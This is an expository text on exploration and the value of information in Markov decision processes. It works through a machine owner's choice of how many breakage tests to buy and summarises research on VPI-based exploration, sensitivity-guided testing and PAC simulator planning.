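An agent can avoid some experiments if it starts with reliable limits on the parameters. In *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Bounded Uncertainty Models*, van Hulst, Heemels and Antunes (2025) assume that the designer can supply a set of models that contains the true one. From this set they compute lower and upper limits on the value of each action in each state, and use them to guide exploration. Another version also uses data as they arrive. If the set consists of an interval for each probability, this version is a convex problem and so is simple to solve. In that case they prove, under mild assumptions, that the agent's policy becomes optimal in finite time. In simulations on benchmark problems, the limits could speed up learning significantly.

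In the machine example, whether the owner can decide without a trial depends on the limits she has for p. If an engineer can vouch that p is at most 0.07, hard running is worth at least 61.3 and she can choose it without a trial. If p is at least 0.08, hard running cannot be worth 60, so she can rule it out before risking anything. Limits of 0.02 and 0.2 don't show which choice is better, and an agent that has to learn more on its own machine must still run it hard to do so.

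A set of models that leaves out the true one is worse than a wide set. If the engineer is wrong and p is really 0.2, the owner will run the machine hard without expecting to learn anything, and will discover the error only when the machine breaks.

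## Work out what information is worth before buying it

How much the owner should pay the laboratory for tests depends on how much better she can expect to do with the results. Suppose that breaks are permanent again, that the results arrive before she first chooses a speed, and that the tested machines have the same p as hers.

### The price of certainty

Ronald Howard gave this question its usual form in 1966. He imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal an unknown quantity before the decision, and asked what a decision-maker should pay for the answer. For an MDP with unknown parameters P, the answer is the expected value of perfect information:

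EVPI = average over P of [ max over π of V_π(P) ] − max over π of [ average over P of V_π(P) ]

In the first term, the planner learns the parameters before picking a policy, while in the second she must pick one policy for all their possible values. If the machine's owner can learn its type, she will run a sturdy machine hard for 84.75 and a fragile one gently for 60, an average of 72.37. Without that information, her best policy is to run it hard, for an average of 60.23. The EVPI is the difference, 12.14.

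Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) prove in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* that the EVPI equals the expected regret of the best choice available now. They call regret "opportunity loss". Running hard has a regret of 24.29 if the machine is fragile and none if it is sturdy, so its expected regret is half of 24.29, or 12.14, the same number as before.

Regret can also be easier to estimate than value. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a shop deciding how much stock to order. Its profit depends on purchasing and accounting costs that are hard to trace to any one order. If those costs are the same whatever the size of the order, they cancel out when the shop compares two sizes. Similarly, the machine's owner doesn't need to know her rent to work out what a test is worth.

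The EVPI depends on how uncertain she is. If she thought the machine had a 5 per cent chance of being fragile, the EVPI would be 1.21. The maintenance log lowers that chance from 50 to about 17 per cent, and the EVPI is then 4.24. It peaks at 12.26, when the chance is 50.5 per cent and the two speeds have the same expected value.

### What a few tests are worth

Real tests give only limited information. If D stands for their results, the expected value of sample information is:

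EVSI = average over D of [ max over π of the average of V_π(P) given D ] − max over π of [ average over P of V_π(P) ]

The planner updates her beliefs for each possible set of test results, finds the best policy under those beliefs, and averages the policies' values over the results she might see. Raiffa and Schlaifer define the expected net gain of sampling as the expected gain from the tests minus their cost.

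Suppose the owner buys a single test. If the test machine survives, her probability that her own machine is fragile falls to 0.45, and she runs it hard, as she would have without the test. If the test machine breaks, the probability rises to 0.91, and she switches to gentle running. There is a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance that her machine is fragile and the test machine breaks, in which case switching saves her 24.29. There is a 0.01 chance that her machine is sturdy and the test machine breaks, in which case switching costs her 24.75. The EVSI is therefore 0.1 × 24.29 − 0.01 × 24.75, or 2.18.

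With six tests, a fragile type produces at least one break with probability 0.74 and a sturdy type with probability 0.11. One break in six is still enough to make gentle running the better choice. The tests are therefore worth 0.5 × 0.738 × 24.29 − 0.5 × 0.114 × 24.75, or 7.55. At a query cost of 0.5 per test, the figures for different batches are:

| Tests bought together | EVSI | Cost | Net gain |
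|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.18 | 0.50 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 1.50 | 3.70 |
| 6 | 7.55 | 3.00 | 4.55 |
| 10 | 8.58 | 5.00 | 3.58 |
| 20 | 10.56 | 10.00 | 0.56 |

Six is the best batch size. The owner can rule out very large batches without calculating their EVSI, because no set of tests can be worth more than perfect information, which is worth 12.14. Tests cost 0.5 each, so she should never buy more than 24. Raiffa and Schlaifer show how to tighten this limit. After six tests, her expected regret is 12.14 − 7.55 = 4.60, and further tests cannot gain her more than that. She should therefore buy at most nine more, so she only has to check batches of up to 15.

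The tests gain their value from being harmless, since a break in her own machine would leave her with nothing to decide.

### Why free information cannot hurt on average

The owner can still follow the policy she would have chosen without the results, whatever they are. The best policy for each result is at least as good as that one, so choosing the policy after seeing the result is at least as good on average. The EVSI is therefore never negative, and it is zero if the same policy is best after every possible result, as Silver had noticed.

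The argument applies to averages under the owner's beliefs. An individual result can mislead her, as when a sturdy type breaks in a test. Her beliefs about the tests can also be wrong. If the laboratory used a fragile batch of machines while hers was sturdy, six tests would make her switch to gentle running with probability 0.74, and she would forgo 24.75. Even free tests would then leave her worse off than no tests.

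### Stop when the answer is clear

The owner can order the tests one at a time and use each result to decide what to test next. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, distinguish this kind of conditional plan from a fixed set of observations chosen in advance. A conditional plan can save money by skipping tests that earlier results have made unnecessary.

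Suppose the owner buys one test at a time and continues only while the next test is worth more than its price of 0.5. The first test is worth 2.18. If the test machine breaks, she stops testing and runs her own machine gently, because the next result could not change her mind. Each survival lowers the value of the next test, which is 0.55 after seven survivals and 0.39 after eight. She stops at the first break or after eight survivals. Compared with the fixed batch of six, this takes slightly fewer tests, 5.8 on average, and raises her expected net gain from 4.55 to 5.35.

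The best conditional plan does a little better, at 5.41. If her machine first breaks on the seventh or eighth test, the chance that it is sturdy is still above one in four. One more survival would not justify running it hard, so the next test has no value by itself. But about a dozen survivals in a row would, and it is worth paying for more tests to see whether that happens.

These calculations are easy because the tests are identical, so the owner needs to know only how many breaks occurred. Six tests have seven possible totals. If each test had its own error rates, she would have to consider every pattern of results separately, and forty tests can produce about a trillion patterns. Krause and Guestrin prove that merely computing the value of information is #P-complete (at least as hard as any problem in NP), even in the simple case where one hidden cause produces several independent results,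 as with the sturdy or fragile machine.

Choosing the best set of observations is harder still in general, even when the links between the unknown quantities form no loops. But Krause and Guestrin found efficient, exact methods for quantities that form a chain, such as the temperatures that one sensor measures over time. Their methods cover both fixed sets and conditional plans, and can handle observations whose penalty depends on the unknown quantities, as when a medical test is more dangerous for patients with a particular illness.

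### The value of knowing about one action

A learning agent has to judge at every step whether an unfamiliar action is worth trying for the information it may provide. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013; first presented in 1999) adapts Howard's idea to this case. Let q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The agent doesn't know the true model, so it has a probability distribution over q(s, a) instead of a single number.

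Suppose someone told the agent that the true value of q(s, a) was x. The news would change what it does in two cases. Call the action with the highest average value a₁ and the runner-up a₂. If a is a₁, the agent should switch to a₂ when x is below the average value of a₂. If a is some other action, the agent should switch to it when x is above the average value of a₁. The gain is the difference between the values of the new and the old choice:

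- Gain(x) = E[q(s, a₂)] − x, if a is a₁ and x < E[q(s, a₂)]
- Gain(x) = x − E[q(s, a₁)], if a is another action and x > E[q(s, a₁)]
- Gain(x) = 0 in all other cases

The value of perfect information about an action, VPI(s, a), is the average of Gain(x) over the agent's beliefs about x. If the owner must choose one speed permanently, hard running is a₁, with an average value of 60.23, and gentle running is a₂, with a certain value of 60. The value of hard running falls below 60 only if the machine is fragile, so its VPI is half of 24.29, or 12.14. This equals the EVPI because only one of the two values is uncertain.

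Trying an action has an expected cost as well, which is the amount by which its average value falls short of the best. Dearden and colleagues subtract this cost from the VPI. The average value of a₁ is then the same in every comparison and drops out, which leaves a simple rule. The agent takes the action with the highest sum

E[q(s, a)] + VPI(s, a)

As the agent becomes surer of the values, the VPI shrinks towards zero and the agent simply takes the action with the best average.

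To estimate these quantities, Dearden and colleagues draw several complete models from the posterior, solve each one and average the results. Solving new models at every step is slow, so they also tried two shortcuts. The first keeps the same models for several steps and reweights them as evidence comes in. The second updates each model by redrawing only the probabilities for the action the agent has just taken.

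They tested the rule on two mazes, with 18 and 56 states. The agent earned 1 for each flag it carried to the goal and lost 10 if it entered a particular square. Each move went in a wrong direction with probability 0.1. They compared the rule with prioritized sweeping, an established method that plans with point estimates, and tuned that method's exploration setting for each maze.

In the small maze, all the Bayesian agents earned more than prioritized sweeping, except those that used very few sampled models. They stopped visiting the bad square after a few tries, because their estimates showed it was probably bad even though its exact value was still uncertain. In the larger maze, they did better early in learning. Solving fresh models gave the best results but took about ten times as much computation as repairing them. Reweighting took about half as long as solving fresh models, but it learned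 late and failed to settle in some runs.

Each result was an average of only ten runs. Dearden and colleagues called the bad square a trap, but the agent could leave it and carry on. The experiments showed that the agents could learn from a few serious mistakes, but this ability doesn't help when the first mistake can't be undone.

The rule also credits an action with perfect information whether or not the action provides any. Suppose the owner applies it period by period. Running gently now is worth 82.27 on a sturdy machine and 60 on a fragile one, because q assumes that she will behave optimally from the next period on. Running hard now is worth 84.75 on a sturdy machine and 53.20 on a fragile one. The rule adds 4.49 to the average for gentle running, although gentle running reveals nothing about p. It adds 6.81 for hard running, although a break would come too late for the owner to use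 what it revealed.

At even odds, the totals are 75.62 for gentle running and 75.78 for hard running, so the rule correctly picks hard running. It would keep picking hard running until her probability of "sturdy" fell below 0.466, but hard running is the better choice only above 0.495. Between those two values, the rule picks hard running when gentle running is better, which is a small error in this case but in the dangerous direction.

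Dearden and colleagues describe their measure as myopic because it leaves out how one observation may prepare for another. They considered the full value of information the most challenging problem for later work. Bayes-adaptive planning captures it in principle by planning over future beliefs, but a planner with limited computing time can still miss it. Pokharel (2024) found in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* that POMCP, a widely used Monte Carlo planner, ignores useful observations if the agent will not need them until much later. Pokharel changed the formula for choosing which actions to simulate by adding a bonus for reducing entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The modified planner did significantly better on a hallway test problem.

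Such a bonus can reward an observation that reduces uncertainty without being useful. If the owner thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her machine is fragile, one test reduces the entropy of her beliefs from 0.286 bits to 0.268 on average. But the test is worth nothing to her, because the result cannot change how she runs the machine.

### When one test is worthless and two are not

The owner plans to run the machine hard because the probability that it is fragile is only 0.05. If one test machine breaks, that probability rises to 0.345, still below the 0.505 at which she would switch to running it gently. So one test is worth zero. If she tests two machines and both break, the probability rises to 0.84 and she would switch. The two tests are worth 0.05 × 0.2² × 24.29 − 0.95 × 0.02² × 24.75, or about 0.04.

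The first break does not change the decision by itself, but it raises the EVPI from 1.21 to 8.37 and the value of the next test from 0 to 1.35. The chance of a first break is only 2.9 per cent, and 2.9 per cent of 1.35 is the same 0.04.

An owner who evaluates one test at a time will therefore never buy the first, however cheap it is. Suppose each test costs 0.03. Two tests cost 0.06 and are worth 0.04, so an owner who looks two tests ahead and considers only fixed batches would also buy none. But a batch of 20 costs 0.60 and is worth 0.80. The owner can avoid this mistake by comparing the cost and value of several batch sizes before concluding that testing doesn't pay. At the original price of 0.5 per test, no plan would be worthwhile, because two tests are worth only 0.04 and three would cost more than the 1.21 that perfect information is worth.

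Radner and Stiglitz drew attention to this property of information in 1984. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) gives a geometric explanation. If there are finitely many actions worth considering, each is optimal over a whole region of beliefs. When a belief is well inside one of these regions, information too weak to move it to the border has no value. Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many possible states and signals, which excludes most studies of how much information to acquire. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives conditions under which the result holds more generally.

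Increasing returns can also appear later. At even odds, the twelfth test in a batch adds only 0.01 to the EVSI and the thirteenth adds 0.33. With up to twelve tests, one break is enough to make the owner run her machine gently. With thirteen, it takes two, so a single unlucky result no longer makes her run a sturdy machine gently. If tests are cheap, someone who enlarges the batch only until the next test adds almost nothing will stop too soon.

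This affects how to divide a budget among several unknowns. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* studies how to find the best of several alternatives with a limited number of measurements. If there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some than to measure them all equally, because a few measurements of each may not be enough to change the choice. An MDP with hundreds of unknown probabilities raises the same problem of where to concentrate the budget.

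Krause and Guestrin warn that choosing observations one at a time, as many researchers had suggested, has no performance guarantee in general. It worked well for the owner at even odds, falling only 0.06 short of the best plan, because she was close to changing her mind. It is least reliable for someone who is fairly confident, as people facing a rare but serious danger usually are.

### What a cautious planner would pay

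The prices so far assume that the owner wants the highest expected value. Other planning criteria give very different prices for the same information:

| Criterion, at even odds | Best result now | With perfect information | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 60.23 | 72.37 | 12.14 |
| Worst case | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 90 per cent confidence | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Largest expected regret | 12.26 | 0 | 12.26 |

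A worst-case planner can guarantee herself 60 by running her machine gently. Learning that the machine is sturdy would raise the guarantee to 84.75, but learning that it is fragile would leave the guarantee at 60. Before buying the information, she has to plan for the fragile case, where any fee would bring her below 60, so she won't pay anything for it.

The same happens whenever the uncertainty set is rectangular, because the order of moves then doesn't affect the guarantee. If nature moves first, the planner knows the parameters when she chooses, as she would with perfect information. So information cannot raise what she can guarantee in advance, however large the set is.

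Without rectangularity, a worst-case planner may have good reason to pay for information. In the variant where exactly one of the day and night shifts is dangerous, the owner's best guarantee was about 68.3. If she knew which shift was dangerous, she could run the machine gently in that shift and hard in the other, for at least 78.9. The information is worth 10.6 in guaranteed value because each answer calls for a different policy, and each of those policies guarantees more than she could get without knowing the answer.

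Perfect information about the original machine is also worthless at 90 per cent confidence, or at any other level. If the level is no higher than her probability of "sturdy", she can already rely on 84.75 from running hard. If it is higher, she can rely on only 60, with or without the information.

Even free information can be harmful under the percentile criterion. Suppose she is 91 per cent sure that the machine is sturdy, so at 90 per cent confidence she runs it hard and relies on 84.75. The laboratory then offers her a free test. If the test machine breaks, her probability of "sturdy" falls to 0.50, and under the same criterion she runs hers gently. However, a sturdy type has a 2 per cent chance of breaking in the test. If she takes the test and follows her criterion afterwards, her plan is worth only 84.25 on a sturdy machine, so the value she can rely on falls by 0.5. She should decline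 the test or commit in advance to ignoring the result.

Someone who maximises expected value doesn't have this problem, because the actions in the plan that is best in advance will still look best after each result. This isn't true of someone who optimises a percentile. The difference is related to the finding by Benyamine and colleagues that no one can calculate a percentile exactly by working one step at a time.

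Minimizing regret leads to the opposite advice from planning for the worst case. With perfect information, the owner always makes the right choice, so her regret is zero before the fee. Without it, the lowest maximum expected regret she can achieve is 12.26, by tossing a coin between the two speeds. This equals the highest EVPI under any prior, because the prior that makes her expected regret largest is also the one at which perfect information is worth most. Six tests would also help her. If she runs the machine gently after any break and hard otherwise, her largest expected regret is 6.4, or 9.4 with the fee of 3.

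A planner who uses the worst case for every decision can therefore stay ignorant forever. Running the machine gently gives her no data, and she refuses to buy any, so she has an even chance of forgoing 24.75. She can be cautious about how she runs the machine and still buy tests, since a bad purchase loses her only the fee.

Earlier work suggests several solutions. Suilen and colleagues recommend a cautious policy but collect data with a more optimistic one. Krause and Guestrin let the planner set a budget for observations, and costs within that budget don't reduce the reward. She can then run tests without showing that each one raises her guarantee. But neither approach gives her a way to choose the size of the budget.

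Xu and Mannor's approach can put a price on information even when the owner is willing to specify the probabilities only partly. Suppose she will say only that she is at least 40 per cent sure her machine is sturdy. Under the worst distribution consistent with this, running the machine hard is worth 55.3 and running it gently is worth 60, so she would run it gently. Perfect information would give her an average of at least 69.9, so she would pay up to 9.9 for it.

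Her caution in using the machine also determines which tests are worth buying. Suppose that she starts from even odds again but will run it hard only if she is at least 90 per cent sure that it is sturdy. Six survivals in six tests would make her only 77 per cent sure, so the six-test batch that was best for an expected-value maximiser could not change her choice and would waste the 3 it costs. She would need eleven survivals in eleven tests.

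If she tests one machine at a time and stops at the first break or after eleven survivals, she will spend 3.6 on average. After fees, this plan is worth 74.8 if her machine is sturdy and 55.6 if it is fragile, compared with 60 for gentle running. If it is fragile, she therefore loses 4.4 relative to gentle running, with 2.3 from fees and 2.1 from the chance that a fragile type passes all eleven tests.

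## Choose which parameters to pay for

The machine's owner has one unknown probability, so she only has to decide how many tests to buy. In a model with hundreds of unknown probabilities, the planner also has to decide which to test. With 100 parameters and one possible test for each, there are about 10³⁰ sets of tests, far too many to calculate the EVSI of every set. Planners therefore rank the parameters by a simpler score and spend the budget on tests from the top of the list down.

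Delage and Mannor proposed their exploration strategy as a cost-effective way to reduce parameter uncertainty. But buying the information that reduces uncertainty the most may not improve any decision.

Suppose the owner is also unsure what price her product will fetch. It is equally likely to be 50% lower or 50% higher than she assumed, and all her income rises or falls with it. If she plans to run the machine hard, the machine's value has a standard deviation of 41. Learning the price would reduce that to 27, while learning the machine's type would reduce it only to 33. If she wanted the most certain forecast, she would pay to learn the price. But the price multiplies the value of both speeds by the same factor, so learning it can't change which speed is better and is worth nothing to her. Learning the type is still worth 12.14.

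### How far an estimate can move

Epshteyn, Vogel and DeJong (2008), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, rank tests by how much they matter to the decision. They start with an expert's model of the problem, whose numbers may all be wrong. In their example, a surveillance helicopter that flies close to the ground may crash with probability 0.9 or 0.95, but the best policy is unlikely to depend on which. The chance of getting a good photograph from a given angle matters much more, so the agent should test that first.

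One method is to calculate, for each action in each state, how far the transition probabilities can move before the expert's best policy stops being optimal, with the rest of the model held fixed. The agent first tests the action with the shortest distance. In the machine's nominal model, p is 0.11 and the owner runs the machine gently. She would switch to running it hard if p were below the break-even point of 0.074, so the distance is 0.036. No increase in p would make her switch.

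The break-even point is easy to find for a machine with two speeds, but a larger model may have a huge number of policies. Epshteyn and colleagues search for it with a variant of Newton's method, which finds where two curves cross by following their tangents:

1. Solve the expert's model to find its best policy.
2. Move the action's probabilities to an extreme, where one next state is certain, and solve the model again.
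3. If a different policy is now best, approximate the values of both policies by straight lines. Find the point where the lines meet that is closest to the expert's estimate.
4. Move the probabilities to that point, solve the model again, and return to step 3 until the expert's policy is best again.

They repeat the search from every extreme and keep the shortest distance. For the machine, the search starts at p = 0, where hard running is worth 100. That value initially falls by 900 per unit of p, so a straight line with this slope reaches 60, the value of gentle running, at p = 0.044. The true curve is still above 60 there, and the next two steps move p to 0.069 and 0.074. The search from p = 1 ends at once because gentle running is already best.

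Computing the slopes takes little extra work, because the equation for the slope of a policy's value has the same form as the Bellman equation for that policy. The same program can solve both.

If the agent can never return to a state it has left, the policy uses each row of probabilities at most once, so the value is a linear function of that row. Epshteyn and colleagues prove that the search then reaches a switching point in a finite number of steps. With loops, the value is nonlinear, and the search could in principle cycle or diverge. The method still worked well on their test problems, all of which had loops.

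### Tests in 100 altered worlds

The test problems ranged from a small windy grid to balancing a pole on a moving cart (5,832 states), and included delivering pizzas while avoiding potholes (4,769 states). For each problem, the experimenters generated 100 "actual" worlds by randomly shifting every action's transition probabilities up to a distance of 0.6 from the expert's values.

The agent tested one action at a time, sampling each 10,000 times. It replaced the expert's probabilities with the observed frequencies, solved the corrected model and used the resulting policy in the actual world. Testing the most sensitive actions first gave better policies than random order in every problem. Relying on the expert's model alone did poorly. In a test on three problems, the experimenters changed the rewards instead, by up to 70 in either direction. Sensitivity order again did significantly better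 than random order.

Epshteyn and colleagues also tried an approximate version on a sailboat that had to cross a whirlpool. They divided the whirlpool into ten bands, and the agent had to choose which band's current to measure. The expert's model gave an 80 per cent chance of no current. Measuring the bands in order of sensitivity worked better than random order when there was a current, and about equally well when there was none.

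All these agents used sampling with resets, so they could test any action in any state without first having to get there. The machine's owner can do the same because the laboratory can start each test with a new machine. Epshteyn and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, which had to move through the world to explore. It rarely caught up with the other agents, even though it learned all the transition probabilities of an action from a single try. Epshteyn and colleagues attributed this to its lack of resets, so the comparison doesn't show how well sensitivity-guided testing would do without resets.

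The experiments also suited the method because they altered every action's probabilities by a random amount with the same upper limit, so a short distance to the switching point generally meant a high chance that the expert's policy was wrong. In practice, some estimates are much better than others. The owner's estimate of 0.11 is 0.036 above the switching point of 0.074, however much data it is based on. If it came from 100 recorded periods, its standard error would be 0.031, and the true p could easily be below 0.074. With 10,000 periods, the standard error would be 0.003, and another test would almost certainly be wasted.

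The distance also doesn't show how much the owner could gain. Suppose a cheap lubricant would raise the income from gentle running from 6 to 6.1 per period, but clogs with probability q and then costs 1 to clear. If the owner estimates q at 0.11, her estimate is only 0.01 from the break-even point of 0.1, so under the sensitivity rule she tests the lubricant before hard running. But a lubricant that never clogged would gain her only 1 in total, while running a sturdy machine hard would gain her 24.75.

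For one unknown parameter at a time, a standard formula combines the distance d with the standard deviation s of the planner's beliefs and the stakes k:

EVPI ≈ k × s × [ φ(d/s) − (d/s) × (1 − Φ(d/s)) ]

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and k is how fast the value of switching grows once the parameter passes the switching point. The formula is exact if the beliefs are normal and the values are linear in the parameter. With s = 0.09 for both unknowns, it gives 6.7 for hard running, where k is 324, and 0.3 for the lubricant, where k is 10. The first figure is well below the true 12.14 because the machine is one of two types, so the beliefs aren't normal, and its value is nonlinear in the parameter. The formula still ranks the two tests correctly.

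Studying one parameter at a time can still miss a pair that is worth studying together. Suppose an overhaul costs 10 and has two steps. If both succeed, the machine's value rises by 40, and otherwise it stays the same. The overhaul is worthwhile if the chance that both succeed is above 0.25. The owner estimates that each step has a 0.2 chance of success, which gives 0.04 for the pair. Even if one step were certain to succeed, the chance for the pair would be only 0.2, so neither step has a switching point of its own. Yet if both steps are in fact certain to succeed, she is forgoing a gain of 30.

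### Spread the tests to reduce error

Statisticians who design experiments often start from the variance of the final estimate. For a fixed policy, Mannor and colleagues' formula gives this variance in terms of each state's expected visits X(s), one-step noise σ(s) and number of samples N(s). If a sample in state s costs c(s), the way to get the lowest variance from a given budget is to choose

N(s) in proportion to X(s) × σ(s) / √c(s)

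This is Neyman allocation, which survey designers use to divide interviews among groups of people. A state that the policy visits twice as often gets twice as many samples, and a state whose samples cost four times as much gets half as many.

Scherrer and Mannor (2004), in *Error reducing sampling in reinforcement learning*, reduce a limit on the error instead of the variance. They consider an agent with a practice period in which its performance doesn't matter, such as a robot that trains on Earth before it goes to Mars. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error from using the estimated parameters for a single step is at most:

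e(s, a) = C / √N(s, a)

The constant C depends on the size of the model, the largest reward, γ and δ. They add up these one-step errors over the states that a policy will visit, which limits how much worse the planner's policy can be than the best one. One more sample of action a in state s lowers the limit by about:

C × visits(s, a) × [ 1/√N(s, a) − 1/√(N(s, a) + 1) ]

The agent samples the action with the highest score. The visits come from two policies. Visits by the policy that currently looks best count if it uses a in s. Visits by the policy that accumulates the largest errors count if a is the least-tested action in s.

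The rule spreads its tests widely because an action's eleventh sample lowers the limit about 30 times as much as its 101st. In the long run, an action with eight times as many visits as another gets only four times as many samples. Neyman allocation would give it eight times as many if the noise and prices were equal. The two differ because Neyman allocation minimizes a variance, in which independent errors partly cancel, while the limit covers the case where all the errors are in the same direction.

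The limit is very loose. For the machine, C is about 334 at 95 per cent confidence. After 20 tests, the one-step error could be as large as 75, and reducing it to 1 would take about 111,000 tests. This looseness doesn't affect the ranking, because C is the same for every action. But the rule gives the same weight to every untested action, however much the planner already knows about it. While gentle running looks best, more than half of the tests would go towards confirming that gentle running never breaks the machine and that a broken machine stays broken.

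Scherrer and Mannor also have a version for an agent that can't reset. It uses the scores as rewards in a second MDP, whose best policy is a plan for reaching the places where samples are most useful. The agent has to solve this MDP again after every sample, but the scores change less and less, so each solution is a good starting point for the next.

They compared both versions with random sampling and with always trying the least-tested action. The test problems were random grids of 25 states and Howard's car-replacement problem, which has 40 states and 41 actions. Their rule's estimated values approached the true values faster in both problems, with and without resets. The policies also improved faster in three of the four cases, but the improvement was hard to see in the car problem without resets. The gain in estimated values was usually larger without resets, where a badly chosen sample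 also wastes the time spent reaching the state.

A simpler score that ignored the current best policy did worse, even at reducing the error in the estimated values, which it was designed to do. Scherrer and Mannor think concentrating on the policy that currently looks best speeds up learning.

Rémi Munos had already proposed in 2001 choosing samples by how steeply they would reduce the error in the value. According to Scherrer and Mannor, he gave no confidence limits, no specific algorithm for reinforcement learning and no experiments. They consider confidence limits important for helping the planner decide when to stop sampling.

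### Pay for simulator calls

Simulators also allow sampling with resets, but a slow simulator can limit how many samples are practical. In *PAC Optimal MDP Planning with Application to Invasive Species Management*, Taleghan, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) look for a good policy with as few simulator calls as possible. Their main example is tamarisk, a Middle Eastern plant that has invaded rivers in the western United States. In every period, a manager can leave a stretch of river alone, try to kill its tamarisk, or kill the tamarisk and plant native species. Seeds drift mostly downstream, so the right treatment for one stretch depends on the others.

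The method keeps a lower and an upper limit on the value of each action in each state, and uses them to compute limits on the best achievable value from the starting state. It stops when the gap between those two limits is at most ε, and returns the policy that is best under the lower limits. If all the intervals are correct, that policy is worth at least the lower limit and no policy is worth more than the upper limit, so the planner loses at most ε compared with using the best policy.

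To choose the next call, the method multiplies two numbers for each action in each state: how much another call should narrow the limits on the action's value, and the expected number of discounted visits to the state. Since the optimal policy is still unknown, the method counts visits under the policy that looks best when every value is at its upper limit. An alternative version uses the most visits any policy could make, but this number is so large for many states that it gives little guidance.

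Taleghan and colleagues compared both versions with Strehl and Littman's interval estimation, restarted at regular intervals, and with an older method by Fiechter. For two standard benchmark problems, they counted the calls each method needed to narrow the gap to a set width:

| Method | RiverSwim | SixArms |
|---|---|---|
| Visits under the optimistic policy | 1.44 million | 14.5 million |
| Fiechter | 1.76 million | not within 40 million |
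| Most visits by any policy | 2.31 million | not within 40 million |
| Interval estimation with restarts | 4.05 million | 19.3 million |

Counting visits under the optimistic policy used 18 per cent fewer calls than the next best method on RiverSwim and 25 per cent fewer on SixArms. It was only slightly better than interval estimation on the smaller of two tamarisk problems, but needed about half as many calls on the larger one, which has 216 states. Taleghan and colleagues report an overall reduction of between 8 and 47 per cent, including the effect of better confidence intervals.

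The savings are real, but the guarantees remained weak. On RiverSwim, after 1.44 million calls, the bounds on the optimal value were still 1,937 and 2,937, and the true value was 2,203. In the larger tamarisk problem, every target gap was at least four times the largest possible one-period reward, while the full range of possible values was only ten times that reward.

Better intervals can save more simulator calls than choosing the calls better. The usual interval allows for next states that the simulator has never produced, and it gets wider as the number of states grows. Taleghan and colleagues limit the total probability of these unseen states with the Good-Turing estimate, which is the number of next states seen exactly once divided by the number of samples. If exactly three next states appear only once in 100 calls, the unseen states have a combined probability of about 0.03.

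The new intervals limit the probability that a planner can give to unseen states, using a safety margin that doesn't depend on the number of states. With 216 states, 10,000 calls and 95 per cent confidence, the usual interval allows almost 9 per cent. The new limit is less than 5 per cent if every observed state has occurred at least twice. In three of four test problems, the new intervals reduced the number of calls needed for a given precision by a factor of three to more than five. In the fourth, the old intervals had not visibly narrowed after a million calls, while the new ones had begun to.

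On the larger tamarisk problem, the method took 167 milliseconds to choose each call, compared with 13 for interval estimation. Since it halves the number of calls, it saves time overall only if each call takes longer than about 0.14 seconds to run. Some wildfire simulators take several minutes per call, so the extra computation is negligible for them.

*Efficient Exploration for Constrained MDPs* (Taleghan and Dietterich, 2018) extends the approach to problems with a limit on the probability of reaching catastrophic states. The planner can visit those states in simulation as often as it needs to without doing real damage.

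### Tests that tell about several parameters

When transitions share hidden parameters, a planner can learn about one transition by testing another. In Schnitzer and colleagues' Mars rover example, suppose θ₁, the reliability of one satellite channel, is known and the goal is to learn θ₂, the reliability of the other.

If the weight on θ₂ is 1 at one position and 0.1 at another, a change in θ₂ has ten times as large an effect at the first position on the chance that a command arrives. When the success probabilities are similar, the second position needs about 100 times as many tests to estimate θ₂ with the same precision. The first position is the better place to test, even if the rover's planned route never goes there. A rule that ranks positions by how often the rover visits them would give it a low priority.

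Designers of simulation experiments also adapt the number of samples to how close the alternatives are. Optimal computing budget allocation samples each alternative other than the current best in proportion to (σ / gap)², where σ is the noise in one sample and the gap is how far the alternative trails the best. If two alternatives are equally noisy and trail by 2 and by 10, the closer one gets 25 times as many samples. But the rule relies on estimated gaps, so a few unlucky early samples can make a good alternative look so bad that it gets hardly any more.

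### Choose a rule and watch for trouble

Epshteyn and colleagues, Scherrer and Mannor, and Taleghan and colleagues tested their rules on different problems and against different competitors, so their results don't show which rule is best. The choice depends mainly on what the planner already knows and what she wants to buy.

She should first remove every parameter that couldn't change the policy anywhere in its plausible range, while checking for pairs like the two steps of the overhaul. If only a few parameters remain and she trusts her prior, she can calculate the EVSI for several batch sizes of each test and compare the net gains. If she has hundreds of parameters and only rough estimates, each parameter's distance to its switching point is a better place to start, provided she also considers the stakes, the quality of each estimate and the price of a test.

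If she has a slow simulator and needs a guarantee for the finished policy, Taleghan and colleagues' method fits best, since it also includes a rule for when to stop. Scherrer and Mannor's second MDP is for an agent that has to travel to collect its samples during a harmless practice period.

Whichever rule she uses, she should rerank the parameters as results come in, because each correction to the model can change the best policy and all the distances. Epshteyn and colleagues' agent instead fixed its order before the first test.

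The most dangerous mistake is a confident but wrong prior, because it makes the test that would expose it seem not worth buying. Suppose the owner puts the chance of a fragile machine at 1 per cent when half of all such machines are fragile. She calculates that even perfect information is worth only 0.24, so she refuses to pay 0.5 for a test and misses the average net gain of 5.35 from one-at-a-time testing. She can check her decision by calculating how likely a fragile machine must be for a single test to be worth 0.5. The threshold is about 19 per cent, so she shouldn't rely on her 1 per cent estimate unless she has evidence that the true chance is below that threshold.

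A model can also be wrong because it leaves out an outcome. The owner's model has no transition from gentle running to "broken", so the sensitivity method has no probability to vary there and will never select it for testing. If gentle running in fact breaks the machine with probability 0.02, it is worth only 50.85, and the break-even point for hard running moves from 0.074 to 0.107, very close to her estimate of 0.11. She could check this cheaply with other owners' records, because at that risk there would be only a 13 per cent chance of seeing no breaks in 100 periods of gentle running. In larger models, the planner can reserve part of the budget for randomly chosen tests of the parameters ranked last.

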